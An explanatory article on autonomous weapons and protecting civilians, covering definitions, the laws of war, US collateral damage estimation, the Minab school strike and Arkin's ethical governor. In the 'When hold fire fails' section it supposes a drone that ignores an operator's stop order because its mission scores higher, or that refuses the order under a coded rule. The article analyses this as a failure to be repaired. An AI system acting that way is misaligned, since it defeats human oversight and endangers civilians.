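# Reducing Civilian Harm from Autonomous Weapons and Designing Robots That Follow Commands

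## Autonomous weapons, the protection of civilians and obedience in robots

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Its sensors and software determine what it strikes, where and when. Armed forces have used simple kinds for decades, chiefly to shoot down incoming missiles, and some are now developing ones that travel, search for and attack a wider range of targets. The worry for civilians is that nobody checks each target before the weapon fires.

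Lawyers, officers and engineers have developed methods for keeping an autonomous weapon's effects away from civilians: forecasts of harm before an attack, legal rules written into software, limits on the time and area of an operation, human supervision, testing, and investigation afterwards. Roboticists have tried to build machines that carry out an order as the speaker meant it, stop on command and refuse only for a good reason. A commander's limits on a weapon are also orders, so they protect civilians only if the machine obeys them.

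US military research funding brought these subjects together between about 2007 and 2009. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), funded by the Office of Naval Research, listed unlawful harm, malfunction and the refusal of legitimate orders together as worries about armed robots. At about the same time, the roboticist Ronald Arkin was designing his "ethical governor", software that blocks a lethal action unless it satisfies coded legal and military rules. Congress had added to the demand for such research by calling for a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015 (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008).

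### What makes a weapon autonomous

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after a person activates it, uses force in response to readings from its sensors (*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, 2025). The software compares those readings with a general "target profile", which might be the shape, radar signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. Neil Davison, an adviser at the ICRC, says the vehicle or victim therefore triggers the strike, rather than the user.

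A weapon doesn't need artificial intelligence to meet this definition. Landmines meet it, and so do the guns that ships use against incoming missiles. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 article on the American law and policy site Just Security, gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a drone that has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s.

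A remotely piloted drone may look identical from the ground, but its pilot watches the video, picks the target and fires. If the drone flies its own route, or stays locked on a target that the pilot has already chosen, it is still not an autonomous weapon in the ICRC's sense. Software that recommends targets to people falls outside the definition too, because it applies no force; a person has to order the attack. (Whether that person examines the recommendation properly is another matter.)

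The US Defense Department uses finer categories. A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon selects targets itself while a person watches and can override it. A weapon's category depends on how it is used as well as how it is built. Just Security describes the Altius drones of the American company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. The manufacturer of the Turkish Kargu-2 says that a human operator conducts its strikes, but a 2021 United Nations report on Libya described its use without a data link to the operator, and some analysts concluded that it had run fully autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this.

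Definitions are also disputed. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, separate a "standard" view, close to the definition used here, from a "demanding" one that adds some higher ability. Britain's defence ministry adopted a demanding definition in 2017, reserving "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent, which let it say that it had no such weapons. Some demanding definitions require that an autonomous weapon be able to rewrite its own rules. Lundgren and Wood object that this decides the legal question in advance, since nobody could test such a weapon adequately and every one would be unlawful. They also find the standard view too broad because, read literally, it includes a chatbot that picks out people online and sends them propaganda. They propose keeping a broad base definition and adding detail for each purpose. The broad version seems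 the better starting point for protecting civilians, since mines have no higher abilities and have done civilians great harm.

In 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, delegations argued at length about whether an autonomous weapon must, by definition, "identify" a target as well as select and engage it. Each added function narrows the class of weapons covered. The September 2026 text includes "identify", and according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained that what matters is what a system can do, not what its makers built it for. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that the 128 member states had accepted a non-binding document, which the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called substantially diluted. Treaty talks continue under a mandate that covers 2027 and 2028, according to the Turkish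 news outlet Anews.

The boundary can also shift during an operation. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks in the area, it is no longer clear that a person selected those targets.

### One attack, step by step

Military writers often break an attack into identifying, tracking and engaging a target. A longer sequence (detect, identify, decide, strike, assess) makes it easier to see where civilians come to harm.

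In a hypothetical case, a commander sends a patrol drone to circle for two hours over ten kilometres of road where enemy crews have been moving rocket launchers on trucks. The drone carries a camera, an infrared sensor and two small missiles. Its target profile describes a truck of a certain size with a warm engine and a rack of tubes on the bed.

To detect something, the drone's sensors must separate a warm, moving object from the background. The harm here comes from failing to detect people. Two people resting behind a wall near the road give no usable signal, so the software runs every later step as if the place were empty.

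Software identifies the object by comparing it with the target profile and producing a score. A launcher scores high, but a farm truck loaded with irrigation pipe may also score high, in which case the weapon would target the farmer.

The software then releases a missile if the score passes a threshold and any other coded conditions are met. It may target the right truck and still cause a disaster, because the truck has stopped beside people queuing for a bus and a four-minute delay would have spared them. Calling this the software's decision is imprecise. The ICRC rejects the idea that the machine decides, and holds that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. In this case, the human made that decision an hour earlier, without knowing about the queue.

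The strike itself could also endanger civilians if a car pulls up while the missile is in flight, if the missile misses, or if it hits and sets off the rockets on the truck. An estimate of the missile's own blast would not include the explosion of those rockets.

Damage assessment can endanger civilians even though the explosion is over. If smoke hides the wreck and the software scores the launcher as intact, a second missile may hit people who have run to help. A wrong assessment can also affect later patrols. If the drone hit a farm truck but its log records a launcher, nobody has a reason to correct the target profile, and the next patrol flies with the same fault.

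### The three legal duties

International humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war, places three duties on anyone who attacks.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objects. The launcher is a military object, but the farmer and his truck are not lawful targets, no matter how much the truck looks like a launcher in infrared.

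Proportionality forbids an attack when the incidental civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive relative to the military advantage it anticipates. Both are forecasts, so lawyers judge the attack by what the attacker could reasonably foresee, not by the number of people killed. There is no fixed rate for weighing one against the other. A drone's sensors might give the same readings for a launcher about to fire on a town and a damaged launcher on its way to a repair shop, but destroying the first brings a much greater military advantage.

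*Targeting people* (Brehm, 2019), written for the British organisation Article 36, describes the precautions, or practical steps, that an attacker must take. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not protected, choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and suspend or cancel an attack that would do disproportionate harm.

All three duties fall on people. ICRC (2026) argues that they depend on human judgement about a particular context, which nobody can hand over to a machine process. It adds that autonomous weapons strain this requirement because the user neither chooses nor knows the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. The patrol drone's commander therefore cannot assess a single attack and has to judge whether every attack the drone might make on that road in two hours would be lawful.

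States disagree about how much this requires. Turkey told the Geneva meeting in September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. So the main question is whether judgement exercised before launch can be enough, and how long it remains sound as conditions on the ground change. A judgement made in the morning probably still holds at night for a gun that fires only at missiles over open sea, but it may be out of date within minutes for a weapon used on a road with traffic.

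The ICRC reports that militaries have so far generally used autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where civilians are absent or barriers keep them out. Many of these weapons stay in one place, and almost all have a human operator who supervises in real time and can intervene. The ICRC also warns that newer weapons, including "loitering" munitions that wait in the air for a target, may erode these limits.

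### Incidental harm and mistaken identity

The people in the bus queue and the farmer would all count as victims of civilian harm, but the causes differ. The deaths in the queue are incidental harm, also known as collateral damage, because the drone attacked a real military target and hurt people near it. The farmer's death is a case of mistaken identity. Measures that reduce one kind of harm may not reduce the other.

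A collateral damage estimate forecasts the incidental harm an attack would cause. It could work well for the launcher by the bus queue, provided that someone or something counts the people standing there. For the farm truck misidentified as a target on an empty stretch of road, the estimate is zero, because it takes the identification as given and either counts the farmer and the two children in his cab as part of the target or leaves them out. A smaller warhead would spare bystanders twenty metres away but still kill the family in the truck. Better recognition software might save the farmer every time, but it would not make the people in the queue any safer, because the drone had identified the launcher beside them correctly.

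How often a weapon misidentifies a target depends on conditions that a test range may not reproduce. According to the ICRC, the risk that an unintended person or object triggers a strike depends on the weapon's reliability in the specific circumstances of use, and the ICRC expects that risk to grow as the surroundings become more complex. In war, the weapon also faces hacking, false signals, deliberate deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons. An enemy who knows the patrol drone's target profile can hide the launcher's tubes under a tarpaulin, or leave a row of pipes on a civilian truck to make it look like a launcher.

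### When "hold fire" fails

Suppose the drone has found a real launcher, but an officer watching the video sees a school bus come round the bend and sends the order "hold fire". The officer is carrying out the duty of precautions in its most direct form, which is to suspend an attack that has become too dangerous for civilians. The order has an effect only if the drone obeys it. The human supervision on which militaries now rely also depends on this obedience, because an operator can intervene only if the stop command works.

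The drone can fail to follow the order because its software links the order's terms to the wrong things in the world. Suppose the officer's full message was "hold fire until the bus has passed the bridge". The software links "the bus" to a different bus, already further down the road, and the drone resumes its attack while the children are still beside the launcher.

An order to stop may also never arrive, because hills block radio signals and enemies jam them. The US directive on autonomous weapons lists degraded communications among the possible causes of failure (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Designers must therefore decide what the weapon does when it loses contact. A pre-2023 version of the directive required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform, after losing communications, engage only targets an operator had already selected. That rule would not save the school bus if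 the operator had approved the launcher before the link failed. Militaries also have a reason to build weapons that need no link. Just Security cites the Russian V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described as an autonomous loitering munition and whose sensors and software let it operate where radio control is unavailable. If jamming blocks an order to call off such a weapon, it will keep attacking unless its designers have built in some other condition for stopping.

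In another kind of failure, the drone receives the order and interprets it correctly but pursues its goal anyway. The designers may have programmed the software that chooses actions to give destroying a launcher a high score and ignoring an operator too small a penalty, so that firing scores higher than obeying.

A drone may also disobey because its designers intended it to refuse some orders. If an officer ordered it to fire on the school bus, a coded rule that blocked the shot and reported the reason would protect the children. But a rule requiring the drone to defend friendly troops could also make it refuse an order to hold fire, if its software calculated that the launcher was about to shell those troops. The ability to refuse may therefore protect or endanger civilians, depending on which orders the drone can refuse and who can review its refusals.

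In each of these failures, the drone fires at the bus after someone ordered it not to, but the repairs have little in common. A drone that misunderstood the order needs software that better links words to objects, or it needs to repeat orders back before acting. A drone that lost the signal needs a sturdier radio and a safe default, while one that gives its mission more weight than its operator needs a change in how it chooses actions. If a rule made the drone wrongly refuse the order, someone must rewrite that rule. An investigator cannot tell from the crater alone which repair is needed, so the drone has to record what it received, how its software interpreted the message and why it fired.

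## Estimating civilian harm before an attack

Analysts prepare a collateral damage estimate before an attack, while the commander can still change the weapon, wait for nightfall or leave the target alone. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes in detail how US forces made these estimates at the time. A later edition has replaced it, but the trade newspaper Defense Daily reports that the new edition is classified, so outsiders have to work from the older text.

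### From the target to the estimate

Suppose the proposed target is a workshop that repairs rocket launchers, with a school further down the street. The American method comes down to five questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected buildings or hazards such as stored chemicals within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using it, spare them and still accomplish the mission?
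4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Would that harm be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and must a higher commander take the decision?

If nobody has identified the workshop, the analyst must stop. But someone else identifies it, and the analyst only confirms that they have done it, so a wrong identification passes into the estimate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff noted in a footnote that, judging by feedback from operations, most collateral damage incidents came from misidentified targets.

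The analyst also checks the surroundings against the no-strike list, a database of places such as schools, hospitals and religious sites that forces may not attack. A school can lose its protection if, for example, the enemy stores weapons in it. Planners must assume that a school or clinic on a military base serves civilians unless someone confirms otherwise, and must record it as a separate facility.

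Lists go out of date, so the analyst also studies recent images of the area. Commands should use images no more than 90 days old, though the joint force commander can extend this to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change nearby. An analyst who has only older images must tell the commander about the added risk. The 2009 edition of the same Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction also set limits of 90 and 180 days.

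The analyst then outlines the workshop on a map and draws a second line at a set distance outside it. Everything within the second line is the "collateral hazard area". On the first pass, the distance is long enough to cover the effects of nearly every non-nuclear weapon in the US inventory, so the area is large and crude. If it contains nothing protected, the estimate is "low" and the analysis ends. Here it contains the school, so the analyst makes a second pass for guided weapons in general, a third for a particular warhead and fuze setting, and a fourth that accounts for how the neighbouring buildings are constructed. The area should shrink with each pass.

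On the first three passes, the line marks the distance at which a standing, unprotected person in summer uniform on open ground has less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound, so people may still get hurt when the estimate is "low".

To get the school outside the line, planners can pick a smaller warhead or set the fuze to detonate the warhead inside the workshop or underground. They can also have the weapon approach from a direction that throws fragments away from the school, move the aim point to the far end of the workshop, or account for a solid building between the workshop and the school. All of these have drawbacks. For example, a buried explosion throws up debris, and a shifted aim point may leave the workshop standing. The Joint Chiefs also warn that the restrictions accumulate from one pass to the next, which can increase the danger to friendly forces and the chance that the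 mission fails.

If the school is still inside the hazard area after all this, the analyst has to estimate casualties.

### The casualty formula

The basic calculation divides the ground around the aim point into zones. For each zone, the analyst multiplies the number of people per square metre by the area and by the probability that a person there would die, and then adds up the results:

**Expected deaths = sum over all zones of (population density × area × probability of death)**

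An attack on the launcher that stopped beside a bus queue can illustrate the calculation, using invented figures for a missile with three ring-shaped zones. A person in the inner zone, which covers 500 square metres, has an 80 percent chance of dying. The chance is 30 percent in the middle zone, which covers 2,000 square metres, and 5 percent in the outer zone, which covers 6,000 square metres. If there is one person for every 1,000 square metres, the zones hold on average 0.5, 2 and 6 people, so the expected number of deaths is 0.5 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.05, or 1.3.

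If the area is ten times as crowded, the estimate rises to 13, even though the missile is the same. Engineers can measure blast and fragments on a test range, but the number of people on a street at four in the afternoon is often a guess, and any error in that guess carries over in full to the estimate.

Civilian harm also depends on where people are. The table shows the effect of adding a queue of 20 people to the original sparse population and moving the queue from zone to zone.

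| Position of the queue | Inner zone | Middle zone | Outer zone | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No queue | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Outer zone | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Middle zone | 0.4 | 6.6 | 0.3 | 7.3 |
| Inner zone | 16.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 17.3 |

An average over time can hide the bad cases. Suppose the queue stands in the middle zone, but only for one hour in ten. The expected number of deaths is 7.3 when the queue is there and 1.3 when the stop is empty, which averages to 1.9 over the day. A commander approving a single strike can have someone check the bus stop first, but one who sends out a drone to hunt for two hours has only the average, unless the drone can count the people itself.

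The American method simplifies this formula. The analyst multiplies the affected floor area of a building, in thousands of square feet, by a population density from a table, which gives separate values for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. A "casualty factor" replaces the probability and is either 1 or 0.25, depending on the kind of place, the weapon and the fuze setting.

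Suppose the school near the workshop has two floors of 5,000 square feet each, and a quarter of its floor space lies in the hazard area, so 2,500 square feet are affected. With an invented daytime density of 20 people per 1,000 square feet and a casualty factor of 0.25, the estimate is 2.5 × 20 × 0.25 = 12.5, which the analyst rounds up to 13. At night, only a caretaker and his family may be there. With an invented density of 0.4 people per 1,000 square feet and the same casualty factor, the estimate is 0.25, which rounds up to 1.

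The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that nobody should present such a result as a precise casualty count. They describe the method as a mix of probability, statistics and "operational art", and encourage analysts to replace the table's values when they have better information about the people who use a building.

### Casualty thresholds and the legal test

The 2015 method compares this estimate with the non-combatant and civilian casualty cutoff value, or casualty threshold. The defence secretary or the president sets it for a particular operation, and if they don't, the regional commander may. If the threshold for the workshop were 5, the daytime estimate of 13 would be too high, but the night-time estimate of 1 would pass. The analyst would then mark the target "night attack only". If every estimate exceeded the threshold, the defence secretary or the president would make the decision, unless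 they had delegated it.

The threshold therefore determines who may approve an attack, not whether the attack is lawful. Proportionality weighs expected harm against expected military advantage, which the casualty formula does not include. If the enemy has abandoned the workshop, even one expected death could be excessive, although it is far below the threshold. An attack that exceeds the threshold might be lawful if the workshop is about to send out launchers that will shell a town tonight. The Joint Chiefs of Staff separate approval from lawfulness in their fifth question, and they add that the method does not change a commander's obligations under the law of war.

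A threshold for each target also does not limit the total civilian harm. Ten attacks with an estimate of four civilian casualties each would all fall below a threshold of five, but together they would be expected to kill or injure 40 civilians. This would be a serious problem for a swarm of weapons that attack many targets in one afternoon.

According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon removed the threshold from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski, then the Washington director of Human Rights Watch and a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the newspaper that this was a loss because a threshold forces commanders to discuss what level of civilian casualties is acceptable before they enter a theatre of war. The Pentagon answered that its estimation process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with data on weapons and strikes. Holewinski's point seems good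 even if the number is arbitrary, since a commander who has to name a figure in advance has to think about how many civilian casualties are acceptable. However, staff might come to treat the figure as an allowance.

Another Defense Daily article quotes an argument for recalibrating the estimates. If they are regularly too high, commanders are rejecting attacks unnecessarily, and if they are too low, more civilians are dying than anyone approved. The only way to detect either error is to count the civilians killed after attacks and compare the count with the estimate.

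### What the estimate leaves out

The 2015 method excludes several of the dangers to civilians in the patrol drone's attack. It does not count people whose presence cannot be predicted with reasonable certainty, such as pedestrians and people in passing cars, so it would leave out the bus queue unless someone had studied the daily routine at the stop. It also leaves out secondary explosions, such as the rockets on the truck blowing up, because analysts cannot predict them consistently. It also assumes that the weapon works as designed.

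The exclusions are reasonable for a calculation that a trained person has to finish quickly, and the instruction states them openly. But the Joint Chiefs also call the estimates "perishable", and an autonomous weapon may rely on an estimate that has gone out of date since a commander approved it before launch.

The instruction offers a technique that might help with moving targets. The analyst can draw the danger distance around each house, school or clinic along the target's likely route, rather than around the target. A strike inside any of those areas would be rated "high", and a strike outside them "low". A patrol drone could carry such a map and hold its fire in the marked areas. The map would protect people in the buildings, but not people in a queue that formed after the drone took off.

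Under the 2015 rules, forces do not need a formal estimate of civilian harm for tank guns, machine guns and most cannon and rockets fired directly from aircraft, on the grounds that the risk comes from where the rounds land rather than from a large explosion. The ordinary legal duties still apply to these weapons. A ground robot armed with a machine gun would probably fall under the same exemption, so its users could not rely on this method to reveal the danger to bystanders.

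For targets that may soon disappear, a forward observer or an aircrew can make a quicker "field" estimate on the spot, usually reporting it by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the field estimate as a degraded form of the method that increases risk, and they want at least one certified analyst in the chain of approval. An autonomous weapon that made its own estimate in flight would have similarly little time, and no analyst would be involved.

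### Software that could warn of a change

Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, looked for ways to catch what estimates of civilian harm miss. They work at CNA, an American research organisation that had analysed several thousand incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. They argue that militaries had long agreed they should avoid such harm, but that nobody had described in detail how it happens.

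Lewis and Ilachinski cover both of the main routes to civilian harm. Sometimes forces misidentify civilians as a military target. They point out that a precision weapon doesn't help then, because it precisely hits the wrong people. In other cases the target is real, but the people watching it fixate on it and overlook civilians who walk into the area. They can also miss small clues, such as an extra car parked outside a building since the analyst made the estimate. In busy traffic, an operator can start out following an enemy vehicle and end up following a civilian one.

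They propose a software aid for each of these problems:

- An alert for people entering the area. Object recognition software would watch the surroundings of the target and warn the operators when someone new appears.
- An alert for changes since the estimate. Software would compare the images used for the estimate with the latest ones and point out differences, such as additional vehicles.
- An alert for a swapped vehicle. Software would check whether the vehicle that the operator is following now is still the one that the operator was following earlier.

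A fourth aid would recognise protective symbols such as the red cross and red crescent. Lewis and Ilachinski mention a field test only for this aid, saying that experiments by Australian forces showed it was useful. The other three rely on existing techniques, many of which have been used for other purposes, but that does not show that they would work over a real battlefield.

The researchers also reviewed an American drone strike in Afghanistan and found that several of their proposed aids addressed its causes. They call this a validating step, but it is a weak one, because anyone who already knows how an attack went wrong can choose software that would have caught the mistake. A proper test would also have to count false alarms, because operators will soon ignore an alert for new arrivals if it keeps going off for dogs and shadows.

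Each aid misses some cases. The first alert cannot help people who were inside a building from the start, and the second depends on which old picture the software uses for comparison. If a compound became a clinic five years ago, last month's picture and today's will look the same. The swap alert would not save the farmer with the irrigation pipe, because the drone followed the right truck all along but the truck had been misidentified. An alert also needs someone or something that can act on it. The crew can do this for a remotely piloted drone, but on an autonomous weapon the alert itself would have to be able to stop the attack.

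Lewis and Ilachinski doubt that armed forces will build these tools. They found no military choosing equipment for its value in protecting civilians. Militaries bought precision weapons to hit targets more effectively, though these weapons sometimes spare bystanders too.

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) proposes a model in which a person and an AI system learn from each other's feedback, and the person adjusts how far to trust the machine. The researchers demonstrated it with a proportionality assessment. The team could reach what they call lawful balances between military advantage and the risk of collateral damage, but the balance became fragile when the surroundings were very uncertain.

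Commanders would most need the help here. The use case shows how the parts of the model fit together, and the researchers leave validation in different military settings to future work. They also want to add live risk information and "stochastic" damage estimators, which produce a range of possible outcomes instead of a single figure. In the bus stop example, such an estimator could show the commander a likely result of one or two deaths and a one-in-ten chance of a much worse outcome, which is more useful than the average of 1.9. Someone would still have to decide how much harm the military advantage justifies.

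### The school in Minab

The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of US and Israeli attacks on the country. The article draws on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The site was chosen through a targeting process before the launch, not by the missiles, so this was not an autonomous weapon attack. But it shows that a good collateral damage estimate can do little to protect civilians when the target itself is wrong.

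The death toll varies with the source. An early Reuters report, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* (Stewart and Ali), quoted Iran's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva as saying that 150 students had died, which Reuters could not confirm. *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (Fox News, 2026) cited Iranian officials for a range of 168 to 180 deaths and noted that the US government had not confirmed any toll. In early April the prosecutor in Minab gave a final figure of 156, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). The prosecutor listed 120 students, 26 teachers, the unborn child of one of the teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. The Los Angeles Times puts the toll at more than 150, including at least 123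 children.

The officials traced the mistake back many years. US intelligence had once identified the site as part of a military compound, and the school stood on land that had belonged to the compound. Commercial satellite images show new walls and entrances separating the school from the base, apparently complete by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. According to an earlier Bloomberg report, one analyst had noticed changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the school as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility, and the school ended up on the list of recommended targets for the first day.

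An estimate that relied on this entry could have missed the children even if everything else in it was correct. Suppose a building has 10,000 square feet of floor space and 20 people for every 1,000 square feet. (These figures are also invented and do not describe the Minab school.) If the database lists the building as a barracks, the analyst counts no civilians inside and the estimate is zero. If the database lists it as "dual-use", meaning it serves soldiers and civilians, an analyst using the 2015 method counts everyone inside as a civilian and applies a casualty factor of 1, which gives an estimate of 200. If the database lists it as a school, nobody should be planning to attack it.

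Two rules in the 2015 instruction are relevant to such a case. The first presumes that a school on a military base is civilian, but this protects a school only if someone has noticed it. The second limits the age of images used for the estimate to 90 days. A recent image of Minab would have shown the pitch and the playground to someone looking for signs of a school. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff stated in a footnote that the limit sets no standard for updating intelligence databases.

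The official findings are still incomplete. Stewart and Ali reported that, within days of the strike, military investigators thought US forces were likely responsible but had not reached a final conclusion. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, then appointed a general from outside the command to lead a formal investigation. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence. By October, officials were saying that the main investigation had been nearly complete for months, but a Pentagon official said it was still going on. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, intended to hold the report until after the midterms at the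 earliest.

A United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran went further than the US military has in public, finding reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. According to the Los Angeles Times, the mission concluded that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

The Maven Smart System, artificial intelligence software made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps commanders choose and manage targets. The officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff had relied on it too much. Staff had entered the school into Maven with its old classification, and some expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. The officials also blamed time pressure and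 cuts to civilian protection staff.

A Palantir spokesperson said that there is no evidence of a fault in its software, and that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence. This is compatible with over-reliance on Maven, which may have worked exactly as designed while people trusted it to do a check that it did not do. So far the public evidence for over-reliance is what unnamed officials say about an unpublished report, and the Straits Times article repeats those findings from Bloomberg without independently confirming them. None of this evidence shows that Maven misidentified the school by itself, or that a slower process without AI would have caught the old error.

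After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, according to a person familiar with the matter. The person said these functions had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many, or how many errors still got through.

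## Weapons that check each attack against coded rules

Analysts finish a collateral damage estimate before launch. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor checks an attack against its coded rules at the moment of firing.

Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received a three-year, $300,000 grant, according to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. He planned to survey military people, roboticists and policymakers in the first year, design the software in the second and test a prototype in the third. Arkin told the magazine that he did not know whether the Defense Department would ever use the result. He described these first steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision" in the conclusion of his original 117-page report, which Schneier (2008) quoted in a security blog post, *Ethics of Autonomous Military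 Robots*.

### Possible, lethal and permitted actions

Arkin named the governor after the device that keeps a steam engine running within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the parts that carry it out. He describes it as largely a "bolt-on" component, so engineers could add it to a robot whose other software contains no legal rules.

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, define the governor's job with sets. The set P contains every response the robot could make in a given situation, such as flying on, circling, or launching a missile from the north or from the south. The lethal responses form a smaller set within P, and the permitted lethal responses form a smaller set still. When the control software proposes a lethal response, ρ, the governor applies this rule:

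**If ρ is in the permitted set, carry out ρ. Otherwise, replace it with ø or with an acceptable alternative.**

The symbol ø stands for the "null response", in which the robot does not fire. The governor also notifies the planning software and the operator of the rule the attack would have broken, so either can search for another way to carry out the mission.

Arkin calls any response that passes the coded rules "ethical", so an attack on the farmer's truck would count as ethical if the sensors had labelled the truck a launcher. The governor checks only proposed lethal actions. If a robot sent a target's position to an artillery battery, the governor would not check that message unless the robot's designers had classed it as lethal.

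### Rules that forbid and rules that oblige

Arkin calls each coded rule a "constraint". The prototype stores it as a record with a type, an origin, a switch that turns it on or off, descriptions for human readers and a logical condition for the software. The record that protects cultural property, for example, has this condition:

**Target identified AND target close to a cultural landmark**

Prohibitions come from the laws of war or from the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when a force may fire in a particular operation. Obligations come only from the rules of engagement. One obligation is "Enemy convoys must be engaged". The software keeps the laws of war in a long-term memory that nobody can change without "two-key" permission, and the rules of engagement for each mission in a short-term memory.

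A single prohibition is enough to stop an attack. If no prohibition applies, there must still be at least one obligation:

**Fire only if no prohibition applies AND at least one obligation applies**

The attack must also pass a proportionality check. The robot therefore needs more than legal permission to attack a target. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that permission is not enough, and that explicit obligations make it easier to assign responsibility for a killing.

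The robot is more restrained than a soldier in one respect, because it ignores enemies its orders do not mention. But it also fires whenever all the coded conditions for an attack are met. A soldier might spare enemy troops washing in a river because they look harmless, while the robot would spare them only if someone had written a rule for that situation.

The prohibitions also depend on the robot's data. If neither the sensors nor the map shows a cemetery, the condition in the cultural property rule is false and the attack can go ahead. A governor on the missiles that hit the school in Minab would probably have approved the strike, unless its data had identified the building as a school.

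### From sensor data to a shot

Some of the conditions for firing concern people. Someone must have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there must be a military need for the attack. The software then takes these steps:

1. It turns sensor readings, maps and intelligence into simple statements, such as "target within kill zone" or "target near a medical facility", and puts them on a shared list known as the blackboard.
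2. It compares its certainty about the target's identity with a threshold set before the mission. If the certainty is too low, the robot may not fire, though it can try to get a better view.
3. It tests every active prohibition against the statements on the list. If one applies, it blocks the attack and reports why. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, it reclassifies the target as a noncombatant and asks friendly forces to take a prisoner.
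4. It tests the obligations. If none applies, the robot continues its mission without firing.
5. It searches for a weapon and a release point that keep the collateral damage low enough. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

The software rebuilds the list each time the control software proposes an attack, so an ambulance that arrives before the launch can still prevent the attack if the sensors detect it.

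In the final step, the software starts its search with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It checks the prohibitions again for every release point from which that weapon would work, because a bomb aimed at a lawful target may still damage a hospital next to it. It then estimates the casualties and the damage to buildings, and keeps the release point with the lowest total. If that total is still too high for the importance of the target, the software repeats the search with a less effective weapon.

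The prototype uses a table to decide what is too high. Arkin's team made up the values for the demonstration.

| Military necessity of the target | Highest collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

People outside the governor therefore make the difficult judgement about how many lives a target is worth, when they write the table and decide whether a launcher's importance is 2 or 5. The table is also looser than the law at level 5, the highest, where it allows even "high" collateral damage, whereas proportionality forbids excessive harm however important the target is.

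### A convoy beside a hospital

The team ran the governor in MissionLab, a simulator for autonomous robots. In one scenario, a drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs flies a set route, with orders to attack enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside two kill zones. In the second zone it finds an enemy convoy with a hospital close by to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south.

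The control software proposes an attack. The team had programmed it to propose attacking every identified enemy so that there would be attacks for the governor to block. No prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and the order to engage enemy convoys creates an obligation to attack, so the governor begins its search with the bomb.

The governor rejects one release point because the blast would damage the hospital, which the laws of war forbid. It also rejects points that would damage the apartment building, since a convoy of this importance does not justify so much harm. It finally permits the attack from a point that spares both buildings, although the people in the taxi may die.

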